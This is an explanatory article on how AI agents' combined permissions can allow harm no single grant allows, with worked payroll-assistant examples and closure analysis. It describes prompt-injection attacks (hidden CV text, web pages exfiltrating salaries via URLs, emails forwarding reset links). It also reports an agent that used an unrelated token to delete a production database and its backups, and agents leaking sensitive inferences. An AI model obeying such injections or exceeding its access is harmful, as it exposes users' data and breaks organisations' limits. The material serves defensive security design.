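# Combined tool, data and memory access in AI agents: when it warrants stricter gating

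## What an agent's combined access is

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it call tools, read data and act over many steps. People usually give an agent permissions one at a time, such as access to a folder one day and a mailbox another. The agent's combined access is everything it can do by using all those permissions together, which can include things that no single permission allows. For example, an agent that may read a company's salary file and open web pages can pass salaries to a stranger, even if nobody allowed it to send anything. Whoever approves the permissions therefore has to judge both each permission and the combination, and it is not obvious that the combination needs its own check.

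### Agents, tools, sessions and memory

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Everything else an agent does comes from the software around the model, which engineers call the harness. The model writes a request in a fixed format, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses that result to write its next request. A tool is anything the model can request in this way, such as a web search, a calendar or a program that sends email. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government agencies from five countries similarly describe such a system as a model together with external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

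Unlike ordinary software, which follows steps its developers fixed in advance, an agent chooses its own steps. *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's guide for security managers, illustrates this with invoices. Conventional payment software matches an invoice against set rules and stops when something falls outside them. An employee who notices that a software subscription is about to lapse recognises that renewing it is a new commitment and asks someone senior. An agent may infer that renewing the subscription will keep invoices being processed. If the vendor and amount are within its limits, it may try to pay, and every component will permit the payment even though the organisation never agreed to the contract.

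A model's working context starts empty and lasts for one session, meaning one run of the agent. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in a blog post quoted in VentureBeat that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". The usual remedy is persistent memory, which consists of notes that an agent keeps from one session to the next. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a page of developer documentation, the memory is a directory of files. In the page's example, a user wants help with a customer's ticket, and the model first asks the application to list the directory, which contains one file on service guidelines and another on refund policies. The model opens the guidelines, finds a note about addressing customers by their first name, and offers to help write a response on that basis. Before starting work in a later session, the agent can read whatever was written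 to the directory in an earlier one.

### How people grant access

A grant is one permission given to an agent, such as reading a folder or sending email. The most common way to give one is to connect an account. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, the user picks an app, signs in to the account that holds the data, reviews the permissions on the provider's screen and approves them. The user can leave out some of Google's apps but must approve every permission requested for the rest. Anthropic's equivalent, called a connector, normally inherits the permissions of the person who connects it, so if a payroll manager connects the company's file store, Claude can read the payroll files in it.

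Other settings control when the agent can use its access. On business plans, Anthropic lets an organisation's owners mark each tool as always allowed, needing approval or blocked. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings ranging from asking every time to allowing all actions. It also describes a card that may appear before an action, with choices such as deny, allow once and always allow. People can loosen these settings later. For the Gmail, Calendar and Drive connectors, Anthropic requires the user's approval for each action by default, but it also offers an Auto mode in which actions can run without approval unless an automated check flags them. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

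A gate is any check that an agent must pass before it receives a grant or completes an action, so the sign-in screen and the approval card are both gates. The screen lists the permissions requested for one account, and the card describes one app and one proposed action. As OpenAI describes them, neither shows the new request alongside the grants the agent already holds.

### Private data, untrusted input and outbound channels

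How much that omission matters depends on which kinds of access an agent combines. Private data is information that the agent may read but outsiders may not. Untrusted input is any text or image that reaches the model and that an outsider could have created. An inbox is full of it, since anyone who knows the address can write to it. An outbound channel is any way for the agent to send information outside. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls the combination of all three the "lethal trifecta". He counts outbound channels broadly, including requests to other programs, the loading of images, and even links that the agent offers for its user to click.

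Untrusted input is dangerous because it can contain a prompt injection, which is a hidden instruction that the model follows as if its user had given it. David C gives a fairly harmless example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs against a list of requirements, and one candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has instructed a system they had no access to.

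This works because the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV reach the model as one run of text, from which it predicts what comes next. Nothing in that process firmly marks one part as an order and another as material to work on. In *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of agent security, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this failure "instruction boundary collapse". David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers fixed the underlying problem by passing the text to the database separately from the command. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a comparable fix.

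The attack's success rate is harder to establish. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 email, disguised as a routine follow-up about a restructuring, that asked the assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside address. In testing against ChatGPT, it worked half the time with a user request that suited the attack. OpenAI also reports that most of the attempts it knows of to extract secrets from ChatGPT conversations fail because the model has been trained to refuse, but it gives no figure. Without a known success rate, someone deciding on permissions can do little more than assume that it is above zero. OpenAI makes the same assumption in its designs, and tries to limit what a successful manipulation can achieve as well as to prevent one.

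### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Computer security has dealt with excessive and misused permissions for half a century, and two of its older ideas apply directly to agents. One is least privilege, the principle that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among eight design principles. The main reason, given in the paper's opening part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, is that least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error. Fewer privileges also mean fewer potential interactions among privileged programs, so unintended uses of privilege are less likely and an auditor has fewer programs to examine.

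For an agent, least privilege means removing any grant the job can be done without, which will settle many cases before anyone needs a more elaborate control. It helps less when the job needs every grant, because the set can't be made any smaller and the grants may still, in combination, allow something nobody wanted.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing authority that it legitimately holds. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turned users' code into something the machine could run, let users name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff had also given the compiler permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.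 A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, with no way to keep them apart. The code that wrote the debugging output was originally correct and became wrong when someone added the extra permission. To notice this, a reviewer would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Hardy's remedy was to give the program a separate token for each file that both identified the file and authorised writing to it. Permission for the statistics file could then not be used to write to a file that a user had named.

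An agent is also a deputy, since it acts with its user's authority while reading text from strangers. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no equivalent of Hardy's fix exists inside the model. The six agencies describe a hypothetical but plausible case in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An intruder takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every recorded action.

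### An office assistant with five grants

Suppose that a manager who handles a firm's payroll has an office assistant, an agent with five grants.

| Grant | Everyday use | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the payroll folder | Answer the manager's questions about pay | Private data |
| 2. Read incoming email | Summarise messages and find deadlines | Untrusted input, and private data as well |
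| 3. Keep persistent memory | Remember preferences and unfinished work | Carries text from one session to the next |
| 4. Fetch web pages | Look up tax rules and suppliers | Untrusted input and an outbound channel |
| 5. Send email to any address | Reply on the manager's behalf | Outbound channel |

Commercial assistants already search files and read email. Claude can also send it, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails*, which recommends having Claude ask before sending each message.

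A reviewer who considers only the payroll grant can reasonably approve it, because the manager is entitled to see the figures and the assistant shows them to the manager. A reviewer who considers only the web grant can also reasonably approve it, because the pages are public and looking at them changes nothing.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can carry information out as well as bring a page back. Suppose the assistant, looking up a tax rule, lands on a page where an outsider has hidden an instruction to find the director's salary, add it to the end of a certain address, and open that address. The assistant reads the payroll folder, as grant 1 allows. It then builds an address ending in something like `?data=72000` and requests the page, as grant 4 allows. The request delivers the whole address to the outsider's server,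 which can log it. The outsider can then read the salary in the log, even if the page that comes back is blank. The manager may notice nothing, because an agent can make such a request in the background, for instance while loading an image.

Payroll data reaching a stranger is a forbidden effect, an outcome that the user or organisation has ruled out. Grants 1 and 4 are enough to produce it, since the web supplied both the hidden instruction and a means of sending the data out. All five grants together provide more ways to produce it. The full set of effects reachable from a set of grants is its closure.

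The fault here is arguably in the web tool, so the tool should be fixed, and OpenAI did roughly that. ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if an independent index of the public web has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise, the agent must try another site or the user sees a warning. An address invented to hold a salary is unlikely to be in the index. This fix needs no rule about payroll, which is a reason to judge each grant separately. But OpenAI claims only that it stops quiet leaks through the address itself, and the assistant could still put the same figure in an email under grant 5. In its guide for security managers, OpenAI advises reviewing each capability "alone and in combination", because access to sensitive data plus a way to send information outside creates a path for disclosure.

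The six agencies would probably not give the assistant access to the payroll folder, since they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A firm that wants the help anyway has to decide whether to assess each grant separately or add a control for the combination. The salaries may leak even if each separate approval is sound. But restricting the combination may stop the assistant from emailing payroll totals to the firm's accountant, which is the sort of job the manager wanted it for.

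The firm can use three kinds of gate. With item-by-item approval, each grant or action is approved or refused separately, as on the sign-in screen and the approval card. Category-wide control applies when an agent holds certain kinds of access together, whatever the particular tool or action. Data-flow tracking records where each piece of data came from and limits where it, or anything made from it, may go. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "putting strings on information".

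## Working out what the permissions allow together

Before choosing a gate for the office assistant, the firm has to know what the assistant's five permissions allow together. The firm first lists what the agent can reach. It then writes down how those things combine and which outcomes it forbids, and uses a short procedure to check whether the agent can bring about any of those outcomes.

### The inventory

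In its guide for security managers, OpenAI advises companies to record each agent's owner and business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. Listing actions rather than products helps because a single connection may let an agent search support tickets, change them, send them outside the company and administer the ticket system, and these actions carry different risks. Someone who approved access to "the ticket system" may have had only searching in mind.

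Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, need entries too, including any that nobody meant the agent to have. A report in the AI Incident Database (2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent met a credential mismatch during a routine task and chose to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched the company's code, found an access token in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to delete the production database and its volume-level backups in a single request. A list of PocketOS's connected tools would probably not have included the token, because the agent got it by reading a file.

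Some permissions also give indirect access to other systems. An agent that can read an inbox, for example, has partial access to every account that sends its password resets there. Willison describes an email that tells an assistant to forward its user's password-reset messages to the attacker and then delete them. The attacker could request a reset, wait for the assistant to forward the link, and take over the account. A reviewer who saw only "read email" on the list of permissions could easily miss this risk.

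For the office assistant, the inventory might look like this:

| Grant | Direct reach | Indirect reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the payroll folder | Salary files | Any password or bank detail that someone saved in the folder |
| 2. Read incoming email | Messages and attachments | Accounts that send reset links or login codes to this address |
| 3. Keep persistent memory | Notes from earlier sessions | Payroll figures or email text that the agent copied into its notes |
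| 4. Fetch web pages | Any public page | Any server that can log the address the agent requests |
| 5. Send email to any address | Any recipient | People who act on the manager's emails, such as the accountant |

A command shell, which lets an agent run commands on a computer, can indirectly do what many other tools do. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, asked a commercial coding agent to list all its tools and sort them by ten kinds of effect, from writing a file to contacting a person. The agent listed 143 tools. The 43 that were visible when the session began covered all ten kinds of effect, and the agent could load the other 100 by searching for them.

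Takashita then worked out what would happen if someone removed every named tool for a given effect but left the shell. For five of the ten kinds of effect, the removal made no difference, because the agent could still use the shell to write files, start processes, reach the network, change the code repository and read secrets stored in its environment. The other five, which included publishing something and starting another agent, needed credentials that the shell didn't have. These counts are rough, since the agent classified its own tools from their descriptions in a single session. Still, they suggest that removing named tools achieves little while a shell remains, and that much of the restriction comes from missing credentials, although the agent at PocketOS found the credential it lacked in a file.

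Researchers have started to automate the inventory. *AgentFlow* (2026) derives one from an agent's program code and checks whether text from a prompt could influence what the agent passes to a sensitive tool. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) uses code along with configuration files, tool descriptions, skills, and the settings for stored knowledge and memory. This broader search probably suits an office assistant better, because many of the assistant's permissions exist only as settings in somebody's account.

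### Reach, blast radius and completed effects

OpenAI's guide gives three measures for judging how much harm an agent with a given inventory could do. The reachable surface is the data and systems the agent can access, what it can do there, and the destinations it can contact. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with security controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision.

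The table above is the assistant's reachable surface. If the assistant can send email without asking, its maximum completed effect is probably sending the whole payroll file to a stranger. Requiring the manager to approve every email would hardly change that effect. The assistant could still read the payroll folder and put salaries, a few at a time, into the addresses of web pages it requests, and nobody approves those requests.

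OpenAI makes a similar point about an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval can limit what the agent sends, but it can't undo the agent's access to sensitive records it has already read or prevent disclosure by another permitted route. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting both the data an agent can read and the external effects it can have.

This is why OpenAI advises reviewing each capability "alone and in combination". It warns about pairing sensitive data with a way to send it, and about pairing a shell with unrestricted outbound network access, which can bypass higher-level controls. For instance, a firm might block its agent's email tool but leave a shell that can upload the same file. OpenAI wants security testing to routinely include such combinations.

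Two examples aren't enough for a reviewer to find the other dangerous combinations, though, and checking every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of grants rises. Five grants make 26 combinations of two or more, and twenty make more than a million.

### Computing the closure

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a procedure that doesn't require going through the combinations. It treats every grant and every effect as a node. Rules of the form "these together yield that" connect the nodes, and each rule can have one condition or several. To find the closure of a set of grants:

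1. Start with the grants that the agent holds.
2. Find every rule whose conditions are all in the set, and add what those rules yield.
3. Repeat until a round adds nothing new.

If A is the starting set, then C₀ = A, and Cᵢ₊₁ is Cᵢ plus the results of every rule whose conditions are all in Cᵢ. The final set, once nothing more can be added, is the closure, cl(A). A set of grants is safe if its closure contains no forbidden effect.

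Eight rules are enough for a simple model of the assistant. Payroll, email and memory each give the assistant private data. Email and web pages each give it untrusted input. Web pages and sending email each give it an outbound channel. The eighth rule is that private data, untrusted input and an outbound channel together produce a leak, which the firm forbids. This rests on the worst-case assumption that a prompt injection will eventually work.

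For example, grants 1 and 4 give an agent access to the payroll folder and web pages. The first round adds private data, untrusted input and an outbound channel. These meet all three conditions of the eighth rule, so the second round adds the leak. The third round adds nothing, so the procedure stops. The two grants are unsafe together because they allow the leak.

An efficient version gives each rule a counter, set to its number of conditions. When a node joins the set, the program subtracts one from the counter of every rule that has that node as a condition, and a rule applies when its counter reaches zero. The running time grows at most in proportion to n + mk, written O(n + mk), where n is the number of nodes, m the number of rules and k the largest number of conditions in any rule. The assistant's model has nine nodes and eight rules with at most three conditions, so n + mk is 33. A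 company with thousands of rules could run this in moments, though writing the rules would take far longer.

As Spera acknowledges, the procedure is the standard way to draw conclusions from simple if-then rules, called Horn clauses, and its theory goes back to the 1970s. Spera's follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), restates the whole method in Datalog, a rule language for databases. One benefit is that database researchers already know how to update such results by recomputing only the part that a change affects.

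### Two safe sets can have an unsafe union

Spera's central theorem is that safety isn't closed under union, which means that two sets of grants can each be safe alone but unsafe together. Spera states it for two agents that pool their capabilities, but it applies equally to two sets of grants held by one agent.

The proof needs only three nodes: u₁, u₂ and the forbidden effect f. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together yield f. An agent with u₁ alone can't use the rule, so its closure is {u₁}, which is safe. Likewise, {u₂} is safe. An agent with both can use the rule, so its closure is {u₁, u₂, f}. This contains f, so the union of the two safe sets is unsafe.

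Spera calls this counterexample minimal and doesn't claim to have discovered the phenomenon, since security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of privileges for decades. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) starts from the same problem, that tool calls can each be authorised but together exceed what any single policy intended.

The theorem establishes that separate approvals can't guarantee safety in general. Whether they fail for a particular agent depends on its rules. If every rule had a single condition, any forbidden effect would trace back through a chain to one grant, and a reviewer who followed that grant's consequences far enough would find it. Separate approvals would then be enough, at least for the effects the closure covers. They can fail only if a joint rule, one with two or more conditions, leads to something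 forbidden. The assistant has such a rule, with three conditions.

Spera also measured how common joint dependencies are in practice. Of 900 tool-using tasks from two public benchmarks, 383 (42.6%) contained at least one. The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench G3 and 36.5% in TaskBench DAG. These figures count tasks with steps that need several inputs at once, which are usually harmless, so they don't measure the share of tasks that are dangerous. In Spera's example of planning a trip to Paris, the agent needs both a price and the result of a visa check to book a flight, and none of this is forbidden.

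Even as a count of joint dependencies, the figure is provisional. It relies on an automated labelling rule that two people checked on a tenth of the ToolBench tasks, and results for two more benchmarks were still pending. In a follow-up, Spera attributes the 42.6% to sessions in a telecoms deployment with 12 capabilities, which doesn't match the original description. The figure does support the modest claim that joint rules are common enough for a reviewer to look for them.

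### The assistant's 26 combinations

The eight rules are simple enough to check every combination of the assistant's grants by hand. A combination is unsafe when its grants supply private data, untrusted input and an outbound channel between them. (Memory counts here only as private data. If an outsider's text can get into it, it needs the untrusted label as well.)

| Grants in the combination | Combinations | Unsafe |
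|---|---|---|
| Two | 10 | 4 |
| Three | 10 | 8 |
| Four | 5 | 5 |
| Five | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 26 | 18 |

The four unsafe pairs are:

- **1+4, payroll and web pages.** A page tells the assistant to put a salary into an address and open it.
- **2+4, email and web pages.** An email or a page tells the assistant to send part of the inbox out in the same way.
- **3+4, memory and web pages.** A page asks for the assistant's notes.
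- **2+5, reading and sending email.** An email tells the assistant to forward other messages to a stranger.

None of the five grants is unsafe alone under these rules, so each of the four pairs is a smallest unsafe set. Each of the other 14 unsafe combinations contains at least one of these pairs. The firm can therefore check any proposed set of grants against the list of four pairs and refuse it if it contains one. Spera proves that this works in general. Every subset of a safe set is safe, so an unsafe set always contains a smallest unsafe set.

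If the firm relied only on removing grants to make the assistant safe, it would have to remove more than one. Removing web pages eliminates three of the listed pairs but leaves 2+5, so the firm would also have to remove either email reading or email sending. The assistant would then have payroll, memory and the remaining email permission. To keep web pages, the firm would have to remove payroll, email reading and memory, which would leave the assistant without access to the firm's own data.

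Choosing the fewest things to remove is an old problem, which Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002) studied for computer networks in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*. An attack graph shows all the paths by which an intruder could succeed. They proved that finding the smallest set of security measures that blocks every path is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, which asks for the fewest items that include at least one from every set on a list. No fast exact method for this problem is known, but they give an approximate method with a guaranteed limit on how far its answer can be from the best one. With four pairs, a reviewer can find the exact answer by eye.

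### Why checking pairs isn't enough

Checking only pairs of grants can miss unsafe combinations, even though the assistant's smallest unsafe sets all happen to be pairs. Suppose an agent has grants a, b and c, and the only rule is that all three together yield the forbidden effect f. Every pair is safe because it lacks one of the conditions, so a reviewer who tests only pairs will approve an agent that can reach f. Checking every set of three would likewise miss a rule with four conditions.

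A small change to the assistant produces this situation. Suppose the firm fixes the web tool so that it can no longer send data out. Web pages still supply untrusted input, but email is now the only outbound channel. Payroll with web pages (1+4) becomes safe because the assistant can't send anything. Payroll with sending email (1+5) is safe because no untrusted input arrives, and web pages with sending email (4+5) is safe because there is no private data. With all three, instructions on a web page can lead the assistant to email the salaries to a stranger.

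The repair is worth making because it reduces the number of unsafe combinations from 18 to 11. The smallest unsafe sets are now 2+5, 1+4+5 and 3+4+5. A reviewer who rechecked only the pairs would find only 2+5, separate reading email from sending it, and could still approve an assistant with access to payroll and web pages and the ability to send email.

It's better to start with the complete set of grants. If its closure contains nothing forbidden, every smaller combination is safe too, so one run is enough. If the complete set is unsafe, a method from logic will find a minimal unsafe set inside it. The method removes one grant at a time and puts it back only if the rest no longer produce a forbidden result. *Axiom Pinpointing* (Peñaloza, 2020) surveys the equivalent problem of finding which statements in a body of knowledge are responsible for a conclusion.

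On the original assistant, before the repair, the method removes each grant in turn and puts it back only if the remaining set is safe. The set is still unsafe without payroll, and then without email reading as well, so both stay out. Removing memory leaves only web pages and sending, which are safe together, so memory goes back. Removing web pages also makes the set safe, so they go back too. Removing sending leaves memory and web pages, which are still unsafe, so sending stays out. The result is 3+4, one of the four pairs. Trying the grants in reverse order would have produced 1+4 instead. Either order takes one closure run per grant.

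### Which of these problems are hard

Spera proves that detecting whether a set of grants yields anything new through a joint rule is P-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Splitting the work among many processors probably wouldn't make it much faster. The result concerns speed, though Spera treats it as a formal explanation of why separate checks fall short. The three-node proof already shows that separate checks can give the wrong answer, regardless of their speed.

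Another of Spera's complexity results is wrong. The paper and its follow-up both state that deciding whether a given set is a smallest unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method exists unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. But Spera defines such a set as one that is unsafe and becomes safe when any one member is removed. Checking this takes one closure run for the whole set and one for each member, so a set of five needs six runs. Peñaloza's survey confirms that the general problem needs only about one test per member, so it is easy whenever the individual test is. The error matters because a firm that believed the claim might give up on a check that takes almost no time.

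Listing every smallest unsafe set can be hard because there may be too many. Suppose a forbidden effect needs ten ingredients, and the agent has two grants for each ingredient, 20 in total. Choosing one grant per ingredient gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, smallest unsafe sets. Finding the one with the fewest members is also hard. In *Complexity Results for Implication Bases of Convex Geometries*, Bichoupan (2022) proves that an equivalent problem, finding the smallest set that generates everything else, is NP-hard. The result goes back to work on databases in 1978.

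Despite both difficulties, a firm can decide whether to approve an agent by computing the closure of the grants that the agent would actually hold. When someone proposes a new grant, the firm can compute the closure once more with that grant included to see whether it makes a safe agent unsafe.

### What the method can miss

The closure's results depend on the rules and forbidden effects that people supply. So far, the firm has forbidden only leaks, so web pages and sending email count as a safe pair. But a web page could contain instructions for the assistant to email the accountant in the manager's name and ask for an urgent payment. The eight rules don't detect this because no private data leaves the firm. If the firm adds fraudulent instructions to its forbidden effects, with a rule that untrusted input and the ability to send email together produce them, 4+5 becomes unsafe and the count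 rises from 18 to 19, even though the assistant's abilities haven't changed.

Missing rules are harder to notice than missing effects. Takashita built a program that checks which dangerous functions each part of an application can reach. In a test on a trading application, it found all eight faults Takashita had planted. An earlier check, which searched one file for forbidden function names, found two. One of the names on its list appeared nowhere in the code, and the list omitted the functions that placed and sold orders.

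Takashita then ran the new checker on a note-taking application. It reported that three of the application's 38 exposed functions could reach something dangerous, but the true number was 11. The checker missed the rest because it didn't recognise one way of passing messages and one way of naming a module. Both gaps were easy to repair once someone had noticed them. Takashita had added a useful precaution for the trading application, where the checker won't run if it finds a destination in the code that is missing from the map of permitted actions. Some omissions therefore cause an error instead of a false pass. A firm could do the same for its agents by treating any tool missing from the inventory as unsafe.

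A shell creates the opposite difficulty. It makes almost every effect reachable, so the closure marks nearly everything as unsafe. That may be correct, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two agents that both have shells. The firm has to describe each shell's surroundings in more detail, including which files it can open, which servers it can contact and which credentials it can reach. A shell with no network connection and no stored passwords should have far fewer rules than one on an administrator's laptop.

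The rules also can't represent a safeguard directly. Spera's follow-up shows that adding something to a set can only make it less safe or leave its safety unchanged, whereas an approval step makes it safer. To include one, the firm has to remove or rewrite a rule, for example by deleting "sending email yields an outbound channel" once the manager approves every message. Approval will usually be partly effective, but deleting the rule assumes the manager never makes a mistake, and keeping it assumes the approval has no effect.

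Finally, reachability doesn't measure likelihood. *X-AgentRed* (2026), a method for attacking personal agents to test them, links two tools when the effect of one meets a requirement of the other, and follows the links to find possible attacks. Finding a path doesn't show whether running it would do harm, because the same sequence of tools can serve an ordinary request or cause damage, depending on the information, the permissions and the state of the system at the time.

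Estimating likelihood takes a separate analysis. Jha and colleagues did this for networks by adding probabilities to their attack graphs and calculating the intruder's chance of success. A firm with an office assistant rarely has such probabilities, but it can still make rough comparisons. For example, pairs 1+4 (payroll and web pages) and 2+5 (reading and sending email) both count as unsafe, but an attacker has to get the assistant to open a hostile page to exploit the first and only has to know the manager's address to exploit the second.

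## Counting data and memory as access

The eight rules for the office assistant class some sources, such as the payroll folder, as always private and others, such as a public web page, as never private. But records that reveal nothing private separately can do so when combined. Suppose the firm's total pay was £50,000 in March and £56,000 in April, and an email in between welcomed a new director. If nothing else changed, the assistant could work out that the director earns £6,000 a month and disclose it without opening the director's file.

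Persistent memory makes this more likely because it gathers such records from many sessions. It can also carry an outsider's instructions from one session to another. The eight rules don't cover this because they classify memory only as private data.

### Aggregation and inference

Database researchers worked on this problem decades before anyone built language-model agents. *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1996 review by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, separates aggregation from inference. Aggregation means that a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. The traditional example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, where each entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. Inference means that someone uses information they are allowed to see to deduce information they aren't, such as a director's salary. Neither requires breaking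 a security mechanism, because the person has permission to read every record involved.

Some aggregation comes from linking different kinds of data. An employee's name and a salary figure may both be harmless until someone learns that they belong together. According to Ashby and colleagues, designers can control this effectively through how they structure the database and label its data.

Sheer quantity is much harder to control. A report of one failed circuit in a communications network isn't sensitive, but a list of every failed circuit may show an attacker where one more failure would bring the network down. Somebody then has to decide how many failed circuits a list can include before it becomes sensitive. Ashby and colleagues advise first deciding what the rule is meant to protect, since the telephone book might be secret because of the names in it, the number of staff or the skills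 of a few of them. They add that some researchers considered rules based on quantity fundamentally unsound. In the firm, a limit of 20 payroll records per session wouldn't protect the director's salary, because two totals and an email are enough to reveal it.

Inference is also a difficult problem because people draw on much more than the records themselves, including field names, the absence of a record, knowledge of the business and common sense. Many researchers simplified the problem by assuming that an inference uses only what the database contains. That assumption fits an agent poorly, because the model has a great deal of general knowledge and web access can supply much of the rest.

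The US government has a fairly narrow rule for such cases. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the individual items don't. That new information must also meet the usual standards for classification, so an official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do. The order forbids classifying information when there is significant doubt about the need to do so.

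A firm could adopt a similar test and restrict a combination of data only when someone can name the new fact it reveals and the harm that would follow. The director's salary would easily justify a restriction, but a vague worry that the assistant "has access to a lot" would not. The test only works if someone thinks of the new fact in advance.

### Identifying people from three ordinary details

Latanya Sweeney gave the best-known demonstration of how hard that is. In 1997, Sweeney examined supposedly anonymous hospital records released for statistical purposes and identified those of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts (American Scientist, 2014). *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) explains the method. Medical data without names may still include each patient's ZIP code (the US postcode), birth date and sex. A voter list has the same three details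 next to a name, so matching the two connects a diagnosis to a person.

The match is so often unique because there are many more possible combinations than people. One voter list covered five ZIP codes, two sexes and birth dates spread over 100 years, which makes 5 × 2 × 365 × 100 = 365,000 possible combinations, but the list had only 54,805 voters. If the voters were spread evenly at random, about 86% would share their combination with nobody else on the list.

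Sweeney estimated that 87% of people in the United States (216 million of 248 million) were probably unique on these three details. The share falls to 53% when the town replaces the ZIP code and to 18% when the county does, according to the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*. Golle repeated the main calculation with the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%, which is probably the better figure to quote.

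Even if a combination of details is unique to you, someone needs a second list that includes you to find your name. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) describes a later test in which about 579 volunteers in a genetics project had given all three details, and Sweeney's team named 241 of them (42%). An assistant with web access can look for a second list itself. If the firm removes names from a payroll extract but leaves postcodes and birth dates, it may not have hidden who earns what.

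### Agents that combine tool results

Agents also draw such conclusions during ordinary work, without an attacker. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search for "non-compete validity". It combines these and tells the employee's manager that the employee may be looking for another job.

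To measure how often this happens, they built 1,000 artificial tasks. In each, two to five tool outputs together support a sensitive conclusion that no single output supports. The model chose from six tools by reading their descriptions, received recorded outputs from the ones it chose, and wrote an answer. Nobody asked for the sensitive conclusion, and the task didn't need it.

The six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the conclusion in 88.6%. The best of them, GPT-5.4, still disclosed it in 86.4%. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two outputs to 93.4% when it depended on five.

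Instructions to protect privacy helped only a little. For the four models that could run with or without step-by-step reasoning, the best instruction reduced disclosure from 89.4% to 86.7% without reasoning. With reasoning, it reduced disclosure from 81.4% to 69.8%, though task completion fell from 97.9% to 94.2%. Qiao and colleagues also trained one model, Qwen3-32B, on examples of safe answers. On a separate set of 500 tasks, its disclosure rate fell from 78.4% to 64.8%, and task completion fell by 1.4 points.

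The researchers deliberately placed a revealing fragment next to something the task needed in every relevant output. That rarely happens in real work, so these rates don't estimate how often assistants leak in real offices. Least privilege can't prevent these leaks, because removing any of the relevant tools would make the task impossible. Any safeguard has to act on what the agent does with the outputs. Such disclosures can be avoided. In one task, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B received identical records, and only Qwen3-32B revealed the person's involvement with the criminal justice system.

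### Judging whether a disclosure is appropriate

Calling these disclosures leaks assumes some standard for what an agent may pass on. That standard has to allow some sharing of private data, since the manager wants the assistant to send payroll totals to the accountant. Most researchers in this area use contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 law review article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. Under this theory, a disclosure violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. To judge a disclosure, you ask whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is sent.

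*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a man with mild high blood pressure. An assistant should mention the condition but not his income when writing to his doctor, and do the reverse when writing to his financial adviser.

The same test works for facts the agent has inferred. The firm should ask whether the director's salary may go to this recipient for this purpose, even if the assistant worked the figure out rather than read it. The accountant who runs the payroll may have it, but a supplier may not. The supplier also shouldn't get the monthly totals together with the welcome email, because it could work out the salary from them.

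Agents apply the test poorly even to facts that a document states outright. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 agents 936 tasks that involved moving information between applications such as email, documents and calendars. In one task, a recruiter's AI assistant had to update a hiring manager on a candidate, and the assistant included a sensitive background-check record. The agents' leakage rates ranged from 32.5% of tasks for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework. Running each task five times raised the rates by 4 to 19 percentage points. The tasks put some pressure on the agents, for example by asking for a briefing that made sense on its own, but never requested the protected information.

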